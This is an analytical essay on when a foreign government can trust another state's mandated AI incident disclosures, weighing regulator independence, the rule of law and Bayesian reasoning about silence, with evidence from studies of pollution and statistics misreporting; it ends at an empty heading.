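# Trusting another state's mandated AI disclosures: the part played by independent regulators and courts

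## How a mandated AI disclosure reaches a foreign government

A mandated AI disclosure is information about an AI system's safety that a law requires the developer to publish or give to a public authority. Several American states, the European Union and China have passed such requirements, mainly for domestic readers such as regulators, customers and the people a powerful model could harm. Foreign governments read the disclosures too, because a model built in one country soon has users in many others, and because a government worried about a rival's AI programme has few other open sources on what happens inside the rival's companies. How far a government can rely on a foreign disclosure depends partly on the developer and partly on what the enforcing authority can find out and who can order it to keep quiet.

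Countries A and B in this example are invented and simpler than any real country. One AI developer works in country A, where the head of the AI regulator serves a fixed term and judges routinely rule against ministers. Another works in country B, a party-state, where a ruling party directs the regulators and the courts, as in China. At the end of the year, each developer files a report containing the sentence "No serious safety incident occurred." The government of country C, which has many users of both firms' models but no large developer of its own, reads both reports. Both sentences may be true, but C would probably have received the same two sentences even if one of them were false.

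If B's developer really has had a quiet year, B would like C to believe it. Reassurance here means giving another state good reason to think that one's AI development is less dangerous or less hostile than it feared. States can attempt this directly. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on ways for rival states to lower the risk of conflict, suggests that a state could describe its procedures for making AI systems safe without describing the systems themselves. Even publicly naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability would help a little. But governments choose whether to make these statements. A company must make a mandated disclosure or face a penalty, whether or not anyone wants to reassure C, so it has less freedom to report only the good news. This advantage lasts only as long as the threat of a penalty is real,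 which depends on the enforcer.

### What developers have to report

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and finds that most have similar requirements. A safety framework is the company's standing policy on which severe risks it looks for, how it reduces them and how it protects the model from theft. Companies may usually redact parts of it before publishing. A model report gives the results of the developer's assessment of one model for dangerous capabilities. An incident report describes what went wrong and how the company responded, and many of the rules set a deadline that is shorter for more serious harm, sometimes only a day. The enforcer matters most for incident reports, because Country C can check for itself whether a framework exists but has no similar way to find out about an incident that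 nobody reported.

### From the rule to the foreign reader

Legislators first decide what counts as a serious incident, and their thresholds differ enormously. Some of the texts that CSIS compared define the catastrophes they are meant to prevent by 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, while others count serious harm to a single person or to property. If A used the high threshold for its incident reports and B used the low one, an accident that put three people in hospital would oblige B's developer to report it, while A's developer could truthfully write "no serious incident". C may then misunderstand the disclosure even though nobody has lied. Companies also influence the wording. Drafts of two American state laws required developers to bring in outside evaluators, but the final texts did not, in at least one case after fierce opposition. One pending bill lets the developer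 decide whether and how to report incidents.

The firm then writes its report, knowing more than anyone else about what happened. It can lie, make a serious event sound minor, or avoid looking for problems, since a company that never investigates odd behaviour in its models will have little to declare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study commissioned by the state's governor, describes how two older industries used the same advantage. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm from smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company kept calling such projections speculative in public. Neither industry then had a duty to report what it knew, so these cases are better evidence of the motive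 to conceal than of how a mandate performs. The California report concludes that transparency needs independent verification. Employees are a partial safeguard, because an engineer who saw the incident can contradict the firm's account, provided the law protects engineers who do.

The enforcer comes next. This is the regulator, prosecutor or ministry that can demand a disclosure, check it and punish a company for a false or missing one. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The checking is much more expensive. An enforcer with a small staff may file the report unread. One that is friendly with the industry may informally agree with the firm that an event was not serious. One that answers to a minister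 may come under quiet pressure to avoid a scandal at a politically bad time.

Courts can correct a regulator that goes too far or does too little. A developer that thinks a fine is unlawful can appeal. Depending on the country's law, a journalist or an injured user may be able to sue a regulator that fails to act on a case, and a regulator whom a minister has dismissed may be able to sue the minister. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, drew up *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) for assessing individual countries. The checklist calls for an independent and impartial judiciary that can review executive power and whose rulings take effect. A government can defeat this safeguard by choosing compliant judges or ignoring the rulings of others. Courts can also legitimately narrow a disclosure, for instance by agreeing with the firm that part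 of it is a trade secret.

Somebody then decides what to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper on models that developers run inside their own companies, recommends high-level summaries for the public and sensitive detail for trusted third parties. That is a sensible way to protect secrets, but country C will probably get only the summary unless it counts as trusted, so much depends on who writes the summary. It also matters whether publication is the default. If the law tells the firm to publish directly, a government that wants silence has to intervene, and somebody may notice. The government can get silence by doing nothing if the law instead sends the report to an authority that may publish it later.

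Last, officials in C read what is left, and they can make mistakes of their own. They may not know B's threshold for a serious incident, or they may take a year with no reported incidents as proof of safety because their own government has just signed a contract with the developer.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Most of the ways a government can interfere involve influencing the enforcer. Regulatory independence means that neither the current government nor the regulated firms can direct the enforcer, in law or in practice.

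C can check the legal part of a regulator's independence by reading the statute. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, list what to look for: who appoints the head of the agency, for how long, and whether the same people can renew the appointment; on what grounds they can dismiss the head; whether a minister can overturn the agency's decisions; whether the money comes from the government or from fees on the industry; and whether the agency hires its own staff. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which draws on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, treats the source of the money as less important than the budget procedure, because a government can more easily put pressure on an agency if it votes the budget every year than if it settles it for several years. The same study regards the nomination of the head as more delicate than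 the formal appointment, and recommends independent selection panels. According to more recent OECD figures, such panels take part at only 46 percent of utility and transport regulators in its member countries, so even in a country like A, ministers may well have picked the enforcer's head without one.

A regulator's independence in practice is harder to observe from abroad than its independence on paper. Gilardi and Maggetti look at how often people move between the agency and the ministries or firms it deals with, how partisan the nominations are, and how much outsiders influence its budget and decisions. When Maggetti compared 16 European regulators, formal independence from politicians accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from them. Germany's financial regulator was freer in practice than its statute suggested, and Sweden's was less free.

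Sixteen is a small sample, and a larger study found more evidence that statutes help. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) examined 87 agencies in Western Europe. Political pressure on regulators could not be observed directly, so the study measured independence by how often agency heads were replaced and how often they left within six months of a change of government. Formal independence did raise actual independence, but modestly. The strength of the national rule of law had by far the largest effect, roughly twice that of formal independence for a comparable change in each. In the paper's example, for the Greek financial markets regulator to become as free from politics as the German one, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the agency the third-highest level of formal independence in the sample.

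For country C, then, a copy of B's AI statute is weak evidence on its own, however well drafted. The result may not hold everywhere, though, because every country in the sample was an established democracy. The stand-in would probably fail in a party-state, where a loyal regulator whom nobody ever needs to replace would score as highly independent. Democracies are not free of the problem either. Portugal's government declined to reappoint the chairman of its competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his treatment of former state-owned utilities. This was legal, and the next chairman will have understood that quarrelling with ministers could prevent reappointment.

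### Rule of law and rule by law

Hanretty and Koop suggest that the rule of law in a country matters more than the agency's own statute because politicians who are used to obeying judges extend the habit to other bodies that behave somewhat like courts. The rule of law means that the government is itself bound by law and that independent courts can rule against it. Philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that core, including whether human rights belong in the definition, but a reader of AI disclosures doesn't need to settle those disputes.

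Some theorists distinguish the rule of law from rule by law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes rule by law as a state using law to control its citizens while trying never to let law control the state. China is the usual example. Country B may have an AI law with clear definitions, short deadlines and heavy fines, and B's developer may fear breaking it. Suppose the same law also requires the regulator to publish every serious incident within 30 days. The law binds the developer, but it binds the state only while the state finds it convenient, because no court in B will order the ruling party to comply.

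There are good reasons to soften the contrast between rule of law and rule by law. In *Rule by Law*, Waldron (2019) argues that commentators have been unfair to the idea of rule by law. Taken at face value, he writes, it involves a regime's willingness to accept the discipline of legality, and it comes in degrees, some of them demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes a proposal to place legal systems, or parts of them, along a continuum. Considering the parts separately is useful to country C, because commercial courts may work well in a state where no judge would touch a question of national security, and an AI incident could be treated as either kind of matter. The rule of law also does not guarantee openness. If A's parliament has passed a statute that lets ministers classify AI incidents, and a court can review how they use it, A can lawfully withhold an incident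 from C.

### Two doubts about one sentence

When officials in C read "no serious safety incident occurred", they have two reasons to hesitate. The firm may not have told the enforcer the truth, or it may have done so and the state may have withheld it. The chance that C hears of an incident is therefore the chance that the firm reports it truthfully multiplied by the chance that the state then releases that information. If one of these chances is very low, a high value for the other cannot make up for it.

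The two doubts call for different evidence. For the first, C would want to know whether the enforcer can enter the firm's building and read its logs, whether it has staff who understand them, how large the fines are, and whether employees can safely speak up. Inspectors can't help with the second doubt, which depends on whether a minister can stop publication and whether a judge, a newspaper, the firm itself or anyone else can publish anyway.

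An enforcer's independence from the firms helps with the first doubt, and its independence from the government helps mainly with the second. An enforcer can have one without the other. Hanretty and Koop report Maggetti's suggestion that the two trade off, so that an agency with little independence from politicians would be expected to have a good deal of independence from the industry. This is a conjecture, but it fits the case here. B's regulator, backed by the party, might get the truth from a developer faster than A's regulator, which has to argue with the company's lawyers for a year. But that would not help C if B then withheld the file. In A, the more likely failure is that the regulator never learned of the incident and so had nothing to publish.

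The two doubts also affect each other. A developer in B that expects the party to dislike bad news has a reason to withhold it from the regulator. A government that suppresses incidents can therefore know less about its own companies than it believes, and any private assurance it gives country C may be sincere but wrong.

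## What a report, or its absence, tells a foreign reader

When a developer reports that no serious incident occurred, officials in country C can work out roughly how much less worried they should be. They need a prior estimate, p, of the chance that the developer had a serious incident that year, made before reading any reports. They also need the reporting rate, r, which is the chance that a serious incident that has happened appears in a report C can read. The values below are illustrative and initially exclude invented incidents.

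### The arithmetic of a clean report

Take p as 20 percent and imagine 100 developers in country A. Twenty of them have an incident. If r is 0.8, C reads about 16 of those incidents and never hears of the other 4. That leaves 84 developers who look clean, and 4 of the 84 are not, so the chance that a clean-looking developer had an incident is 4/84, or 4.8 percent. The general formula replaces these head counts with probabilities. Unreported incidents make up p(1 − r) of all cases, and cases in which C reads of no incident make up 1 − pr. The chance that an incident happened although nobody reported one is therefore

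p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If r is 1, the result is zero and C need not worry. If r is 0, the result is p, and C has learned nothing from the report.

The formula accounts for C's doubts about the firm and the state by setting r = a × b, where a is the chance that the enforcer learns of the incident from the firm (extraction) and b is the chance that it then makes the incident public (release). A's independent enforcer misses one incident in five but publishes everything it finds. Suppose that firms in B hide nothing from the party's regulator, which publishes one incident in ten. The table shows the result for each country and what C would gain if each improved on its weak point, with p at 20 percent in every row.

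| Enforcer | a | b | r | Chance of an incident after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| A with better inspectors | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| B, controlling | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.4% |
| B, publishing twice as much | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.7% |

B's regulator knows more about its companies than A's does, but C learns almost nothing from that knowledge. A clean report from B lowers C's estimate only from 20 percent to 18.4 percent. Even this small change relies on the generous assumption that companies in B hide nothing from the regulator.

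C may not know which type of enforcer it is dealing with. Suppose it considers both equally likely. Out of 200 developers, 100 under each type, 182 look clean, and 22 of those (12.1 percent) had an incident. That is slightly higher than 11.6 percent, the midpoint between the two types' rates of 4.8 and 18.4 percent, because more developers look clean under a controlling state and they make up more than half of the clean reports C reads.

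C can use the same reasoning to judge the enforcer. One published incident multiplies the odds that the enforcer is independent rather than controlling by eight, because A's type publishes 16 incidents for every 2 from B's. Each clean year shifts the odds toward a controlling enforcer, but by much less. If C starts with even odds and keeps its 20 percent estimate, it should put the chance of a controlling enforcer at 68 percent after five consecutive clean years from one developer, and at 82 percent after ten. C would also start to wonder whether 20 percent had been too high. A clean record fits a safe developer and a silent regulator about equally well, so C needs other evidence to tell them apart.

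### Grave incidents

Using a single value of b for every incident is too simple. A government has little reason to suppress a report of a minor fault but a strong reason to suppress one of a disaster, so release probably becomes less likely as incidents get worse.

Suppose the chance of a grave incident is 5 percent. If r is 0.8, silence about grave incidents lowers that chance to 1.0 percent. If B discloses only one grave incident in twenty, so that r is 0.05, silence lowers it only to 4.8 percent. These figures stay the same even if B publishes every minor incident within a day. An official in C who sees a long list of small faults from B may conclude that B is open, and then trust its silence about grave incidents, where that silence is least informative.

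*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) derives this pattern from a ruler's incentives. In its model, the media sometimes uncover news about the regime, the ruler decides whether it is worth suppressing, and citizens then decide whether to revolt. The ruler suppresses only news worse than a certain threshold, which depends on how good the media are at uncovering news. If they usually find it, citizens treat an absence of news as a sign of censorship, so the ruler gains less from censorship and uses it only for very bad news. If the media are weak, citizens assume there was nothing to find, and he can safely suppress even moderately bad news.

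The model is about citizens and newspapers, but a foreign government deciding whether to admit B's AI models is in a similar position to the citizens, and B's regulator does the job of the newspapers. On that reading, a more capable regulator in B would lead the party to release more. The party would then withhold only the worst incidents, which C most needs to know about.

Counting incidents gives C only a weak check on B. It would reveal a problem if developers elsewhere reported about 30 incidents a year and B's reported 3, but not if B published exactly the number C expects and chose the harmless ones. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) shows this weakness by analysing a sender whose audience can see how often each message arrives but not the rule that produces the messages. Such a sender can change which cases get which message without anyone noticing, as long as the totals stay the same.

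### When to believe an admission

Suppose that B's regulator announces that a developer did have a serious incident. If nobody ever invents incidents, C should believe the announcement completely and raise its estimate from 20 percent to 100. A denial from the same regulator would lower the estimate only to 18.4 percent. A controlled regulator can be much more credible when it reports bad news than when it reports good news, because it normally has every reason to withhold bad news.

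This changes quickly if the state sometimes has a reason to make an accusation. If 800 of 1,000 developers have a quiet year, and one in a hundred of those is the subject of a false or badly exaggerated report, C reads 8 such reports. In A, where C also reads of 160 real incidents, an announcement is still 95 percent likely to be true. In B, where C reads of only 20 real incidents, the same 8 false reports lower the figure to 71 percent because true reports are so much rarer.

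A regulator is most likely to invent an incident at a firm that is out of favour with the ruling party. The party may want to discipline a founder who has become too prominent, or to help a competitor, and a safety finding is a respectable pretext. For such a firm the usual pattern reverses, and a clean report is more trustworthy than an announced incident. Suppose the regulator publishes every real incident at the firm and invents one in a fifth of the years without any. An announcement is then only 56 percent likely to be true. A clean report is good evidence because the regulator was looking for faults and would have published any it found. C therefore needs to know how the firm stands with the party before it can interpret either kind of report.

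Apart from any role they play in the release of reports, independent courts make it risky for A's regulator to invent a finding, because the developer can challenge it before a judge. In B, the developer would probably apologise whether or not the incident happened, so C should not treat the apology as confirmation.

Two other kinds of admission deserve less credit than they seem to. A state gives up nothing by confirming news that has already leaked. It may also admit a small fault to stop discussion of a larger one, in which case C can be misled about what happened even if everything in the announcement is true.

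### Is silence bad news?

One argument in economics implies that a reader in C's position shouldn't need much help from an enforcer. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) illustrates it with a monopolist selling boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says there are at least six, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by speaking, and full disclosure follows even though no law requires it, a result economists call unravelling.

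Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If this applied to AI incidents, C could read a missing report as an admission of the worst, and the only foreign law it would need is one against lying. But Milgrom states that the buyer must be able to verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know," and C cannot verify that statement. Unlike the seller of a box of apples, an honest developer may also have nothing to show, because there may have been no incident.

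*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why unravelling stops. In its model, a manager sometimes receives information and sometimes doesn't, and one who received none cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing therefore cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news. They mark the firm down a little, to an average of the two cases, so a manager with bad news is happy to stay silent.

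Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, uses Bayes' rule to work out what silence means. The chance that a silent seller is hiding something is the chance that he has information bad enough to hide, divided by the total chance of silence. If p is the chance that there is something to report and 1 − r is the chance that the firm withholds it, the result is p(1 − r) / (1 − pr), the same formula as for a clean report.

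In Dye's model, the seller also chooses how much to withhold, and he withholds less when buyers are more confident that he has information. Solving the model's equation with penalties set to zero shows that a seller with information keeps quiet 39 percent of the time if buyers think it equally likely that he has information or has none. If they are 90 percent sure that he has information, he keeps quiet only 18 percent of the time, because buyers are less likely to believe that he is silent for lack of information.

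This gives C different grounds for trusting different kinds of disclosure. Where a law requires the developer to test every new model, C knows that results exist, so a missing result looks bad, much as Grossman describes. A missing incident report could always mean that there was nothing to report. A legislature can partly remove this ambiguity by requiring regular checks with dated results.

Drug companies have shown that a duty to report is not enough when outsiders can't tell how much there is to report. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), which uses trials of medicines already on the market as its motivating case, notes that companies must by law report the results of all such trials, but do not register them in advance and sometimes conceal or delay the findings. Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, delayed releasing trial data that linked the drug to heart problems.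 The paper finds that a sender's inability to commit fully matters only when the reader is unsure of the sender's capacity. A doctor who had known which trials Merck was running could have asked for the missing results.

A developer can also stay silent because it doesn't know what its readers want to hear (*Silence is Safest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A report that a model is very good at finding software flaws might please a customer and alarm C's defence ministry. C would therefore be wrong to treat every gap in reporting as evidence of an incident.

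In practice, readers tend to make the opposite mistake and are not suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player knew something and could disclose it to another or say nothing. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. Many of the uninformed players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Officials in C get hardly any such feedback, because they rarely find out about an incident that B successfully hid.

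Even a truthful report can mislead if it is short. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. C should read a developer's public summary the same way. If the summary gives the five best results out of forty tests, the other thirty-five are at best about as good as the fifth.

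### What a penalty changes

A penalty raises extraction only if it makes silence unprofitable, and Dye's 2015 model shows that many penalties do not. Suppose the law sets the fine for hiding an incident at three times what the developer gains by hiding it, and the enforcer catches one case in four. The expected fine is then three quarters of the gain, so a developer that cares only about money hides the incident, as it would with no fine. The fine changes that decision only when the expected fine exceeds the gain, so C should ask about the enforcer's inspectors as well as the maximum penalty in the statute.

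Dye also finds that raising the damages can make sellers disclose less often, because buyers in the model receive the damages. They will pay more for a product whose seller said nothing, since they may get compensation later, and the higher price makes silence more attractive to sellers. This part of the result does not apply to a fine paid to A's treasury, which gives C no compensation and therefore no reason to value silence more.

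### How trust can collapse

So far r has been fixed for each country. But governments write their reporting laws knowing that outsiders will discount the results, and they can adjust the law to make up for a regulator that outsiders doubt. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a government in this position.

Their example is a head of state who wants a firm to invest in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is bad, and a small one in between. The leader values a large investment at 2 and a small one at 1. She publicly orders a report from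 the central bank and sets the rules for it. The bank follows those rules with some probability, which is its credibility. Otherwise the leader learns the truth and secretly chooses the report's contents. The firm sees only the report.

With a fully credible bank, the leader orders a deliberately blurred report, which is favourable in three quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. A favourable report makes the firm exactly 75 percent sure that the economy is good, and it invests 2. After an unfavourable report it still invests 1, and its average investment is 3/2. Its average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

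If the bank's credibility falls to 2/3, the blurred report no longer works, because a favourable one may have come from the leader. She therefore orders a report that reveals the truth completely. It is unfavourable in every bad economy unless she interferes, which she does a third of the time. With p as the even chance of a bad economy and r as 2/3, the formula from the start of this section gives a 25 percent chance of a bad economy after a favourable report. The firm is again just sure enough to invest 2 after a favourable report, but it invests nothing after an unfavourable one, so average investment is 4/3.

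If credibility drops slightly further, to 0.65, even a fully revealing report leaves the firm only 74 percent sure after a favourable result. The leader has no more information to offer, so the firm makes a small investment whatever the report says, and average investment falls abruptly from 4/3 to 1. The decline was gradual before this point, and between full credibility and 3/4 the leader lost nothing, because a more revealing report made up for the weaker bank.

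Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the sender would prefer some truths to others, such a collapse is possible for some starting beliefs and some level of credibility. They also show that it rarely happens at full credibility, so a small first doubt about a fully credible institution is usually harmless.

A small change in A can also have a large effect on its dealings with C if C uses a fixed standard. Suppose C lets its hospitals use a foreign model only if the chance of a hidden incident is at most 5 percent. With p at 20 percent and r at 0.8, that chance is 4.8 percent, so A's developers pass. Then a minister in A starts to block one incident report in forty. Release falls from 1 to 0.975, r falls to 0.78, and the chance of a hidden incident rises to 5.2 percent. Every clean report from A now fails the standard, including all the true ones. A could fix this with better inspectors,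 but it may not know how close it was to the limit.

### Gaining from a weaker institution

The firm in the central bank example does better when the bank is less credible. Its average profit is 1/3 at a credibility of 2/3, compared with 1/4 at full credibility. When people doubt the bank, its leader has to release more bad news for anyone to believe the good news, rather than blurring the report as the leader of a fully trusted bank can. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

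It could happen with AI laws, because a government that knows outsiders doubt its regulator has a reason to write a stricter law than its neighbours, with shorter deadlines and more detail. A strict statute may therefore be a response to low credibility. C would benefit from the strictness only if the regulator follows the law fairly often when the result hurts the government, and the government still thinks it can persuade C of something. B's release rate of one in ten is far too low to meet either condition. In the example, a leader in B's position gives up on informing the firm.

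The model assigns credibility a single value in all circumstances, but Lipnowski and colleagues show that their results extend to institutions whose credibility varies with the truth they have to report. That case is closer to the problem of grave incidents. In the central bank example, when the report is fully revealing, an honest bank and an interfering leader say the same thing in a good economy, so only the bank's independence in a bad economy affects what the firm can conclude. Similarly, watching B's regulator behave impeccably through several quiet years tells C little about how it would report a grave incident.

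### Giving the decision to somebody else

A government harmed by its readers' mistrust can be better off with less control over the news. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, the ruler always gains if he can commit to censoring slightly less. When a piece of bad news arrives, he compares what he would lose by letting it out with what he would lose by stopping it. He ignores that routinely stopping such news makes citizens suspicious whenever they hear nothing. They would be less suspicious if they believed a promise to censor less, but they know he would want to break it the next time bad news came. One solution is to let somebody else decide, preferably an official who loses more by censoring than the ruler does.

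Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the best-known historical case for this kind of self-restraint in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings had often failed to honour their debts, so lenders were wary of them. After the Revolution of 1688, the Crown depended on Parliament for money, and judges became harder to remove. North and Weingast argue that lenders believed the government's promises because it could no longer easily break them, which let it borrow much more on better terms. Economic historians still dispute how much the constitution contributed to the later fall in interest rates.

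Giandomenico Majone applied similar reasoning to regulatory agencies in the 1990s. An elected government cannot bind its successors and may change its mind before the next election, so its long-term promises are weak. It can strengthen them by handing the matter to an agency with its own legal powers, whose head cares more about the agency's task than about the government's popularity. The agency's aims must differ from the government's, because if an AI regulator would always make the same decision as the minister, C gains nothing from having the regulator make it.

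A government that delegates a power can usually take it back by amending the statute, cutting the budget or waiting for the agency head's term to end. Delegation is most convincing where taking the power back is slow and public, and where a court may stop it. This fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that a country's rule of law matters more to an agency's actual independence than the agency's own statute does. B's ruling party has the same problem as the English kings. It might gain from a regulator that outsiders believed, but it can't create one simply by passing a law, because no court in B would protect a regulator that refused the party's orders.

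A state like B may also not want to limit its own ability to suppress reports. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that making censorship harder helps a ruler only if it is already fairly difficult. Where censorship is very easy, making it slightly harder leaves him worse off, because he still censors heavily and citizens barely change their minds. If the same holds for AI incidents, a state like A has an interest in making suppression harder for itself, while a state like B would have to make it much harder before seeing any benefit.

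Delegation is also weakest in the cases that matter most. Shadmehr and Bernhardt think that a ruler could commit to slightly less censorship but probably not to much less. An official who expected news to bring down the regime and himself would suppress it even if the rules forbade it. A's regulator has less to fear, but its head may sincerely agree with ministers that the theft of a military model should stay secret.

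The people who lent money to the English government were well represented in Parliament and could defend their interests there, but C has no seats in A's parliament. It relies on journalists, opposition parties and injured users in A to demand publication for their own reasons. This works well when an incident has harmed people in A. If a model built in A fails only in C's hospitals, there may be nobody in A with a strong reason to object when the regulator keeps quiet.

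## Evidence on how control of the reporter changes what is reported

Nobody has yet measured what share of AI incidents is reported. The laws are new, there are few reports, and a researcher would need a separate count of incidents to compare them with. Some other fields have a separate measure. Satellites record the lights of countries whose governments report economic growth, and instruments in South Korea have detected a gas that no government admitted its factories were making. Researchers have used measurements like these to estimate how inaccurate official figures are, and sometimes how the inaccuracy changes when someone else does the reporting.

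### When the firm pays its inspector

The cleanest test of independence took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where some factories were randomly assigned an independent auditor. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, although an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them.

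Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of an audit. A technical agency then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, and late in the experiment the agencies made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too.

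Where plants hired their own auditors, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new arrangement, such false reports fell by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the difference. The plants with independent auditors also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

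The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. A government that copied the random assignment but left out the surprise visits might see much less improvement. The experiment also tested only independence from firms. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings and helped to run the trial, so the result is strong evidence about how to get accurate information from firms, but it doesn't show whether a government would release what it learned.

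European car testing had a conflict of interest similar to the one in Gujarat, because a manufacturer could choose which EU country's authority approved a new model and paid the company that ran the tests. Volkswagen cheated without needing a lenient tester, by installing software that recognised a laboratory test and switched the pollution controls fully on. The software also fooled American regulators. In the spring of 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting to the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

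Germany and the United States both had independent courts throughout, but the courts could do nothing while nobody outside Volkswagen knew about the software. After it was discovered, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and a German court later convicted several former managers. The prospect of such penalties probably deters some firms, but it did not deter Volkswagen for most of a decade.

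### When officials report on themselves

Governments also report on their own performance, often through local officials whose careers depend on the results. Chinese city leaders, for example, have been judged by their superiors partly on environmental targets since 2005. For years the leaders' own staff handled the air quality readings. The central government then automated the monitoring, on different dates in different cities.

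Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used those dates to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares readings just before and just after a sudden change. Weather and factory output vary from day to day, but they are unlikely to jump in many cities on the very day each one's new monitor starts work. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automated readings were accurate, the earlier ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Residents searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the change, which suggests that the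 old figures had led them to worry too little.

The manipulation continued after automation. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private companies, in an arrangement much like Gujarat's. It chose and paid the companies, and gave each a scattered set of cities so that none would grow too close to local politicians.

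*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how cities got around this. The companies were also major suppliers of environmental equipment, and a city was free to give other business to the company that monitored its air. The chance that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5 percent, and the increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Local authorities also took less action against air pollution from factories within 15 kilometres of a station. By the study's rough estimate, these deals cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them.

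This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Cities chose whether to give out contracts, satellite readings of air quality are imprecise, and the study infers collusion from timing, with no record of a bargain. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for air quality to improve only at ground level and only after a purchase. An independent AI evaluator could face the same temptation if the developer it examines might later buy its other services.

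In China, local statistical offices are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments set their budgets and decide their promotions, and local leaders do better in their careers if growth is high. The national bureau knows this and corrects the local growth figures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, report that since the mid-2000s the provinces' figures have added up to about 5 percent more than the national total. They checked the corrections against records of value-added tax, which firms have little reason to overpay. The corrections looked about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small after that. They estimate that true growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate. In a separate estimate based on night-time lights, electricity use, rail freight and other indicators,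 the corrections were also too small after 2008.

In each of these Chinese cases, the central government tried to get the truth from officials below it and only partly succeeded. In the numerical example, country B's extraction was set at 1, on the assumption that firms hide nothing from a regulator backed by the party. These cases suggest that 1 is too high, particularly if a city government supports a developer because it hopes to take credit for the developer's success.

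### When a national government wants a good figure

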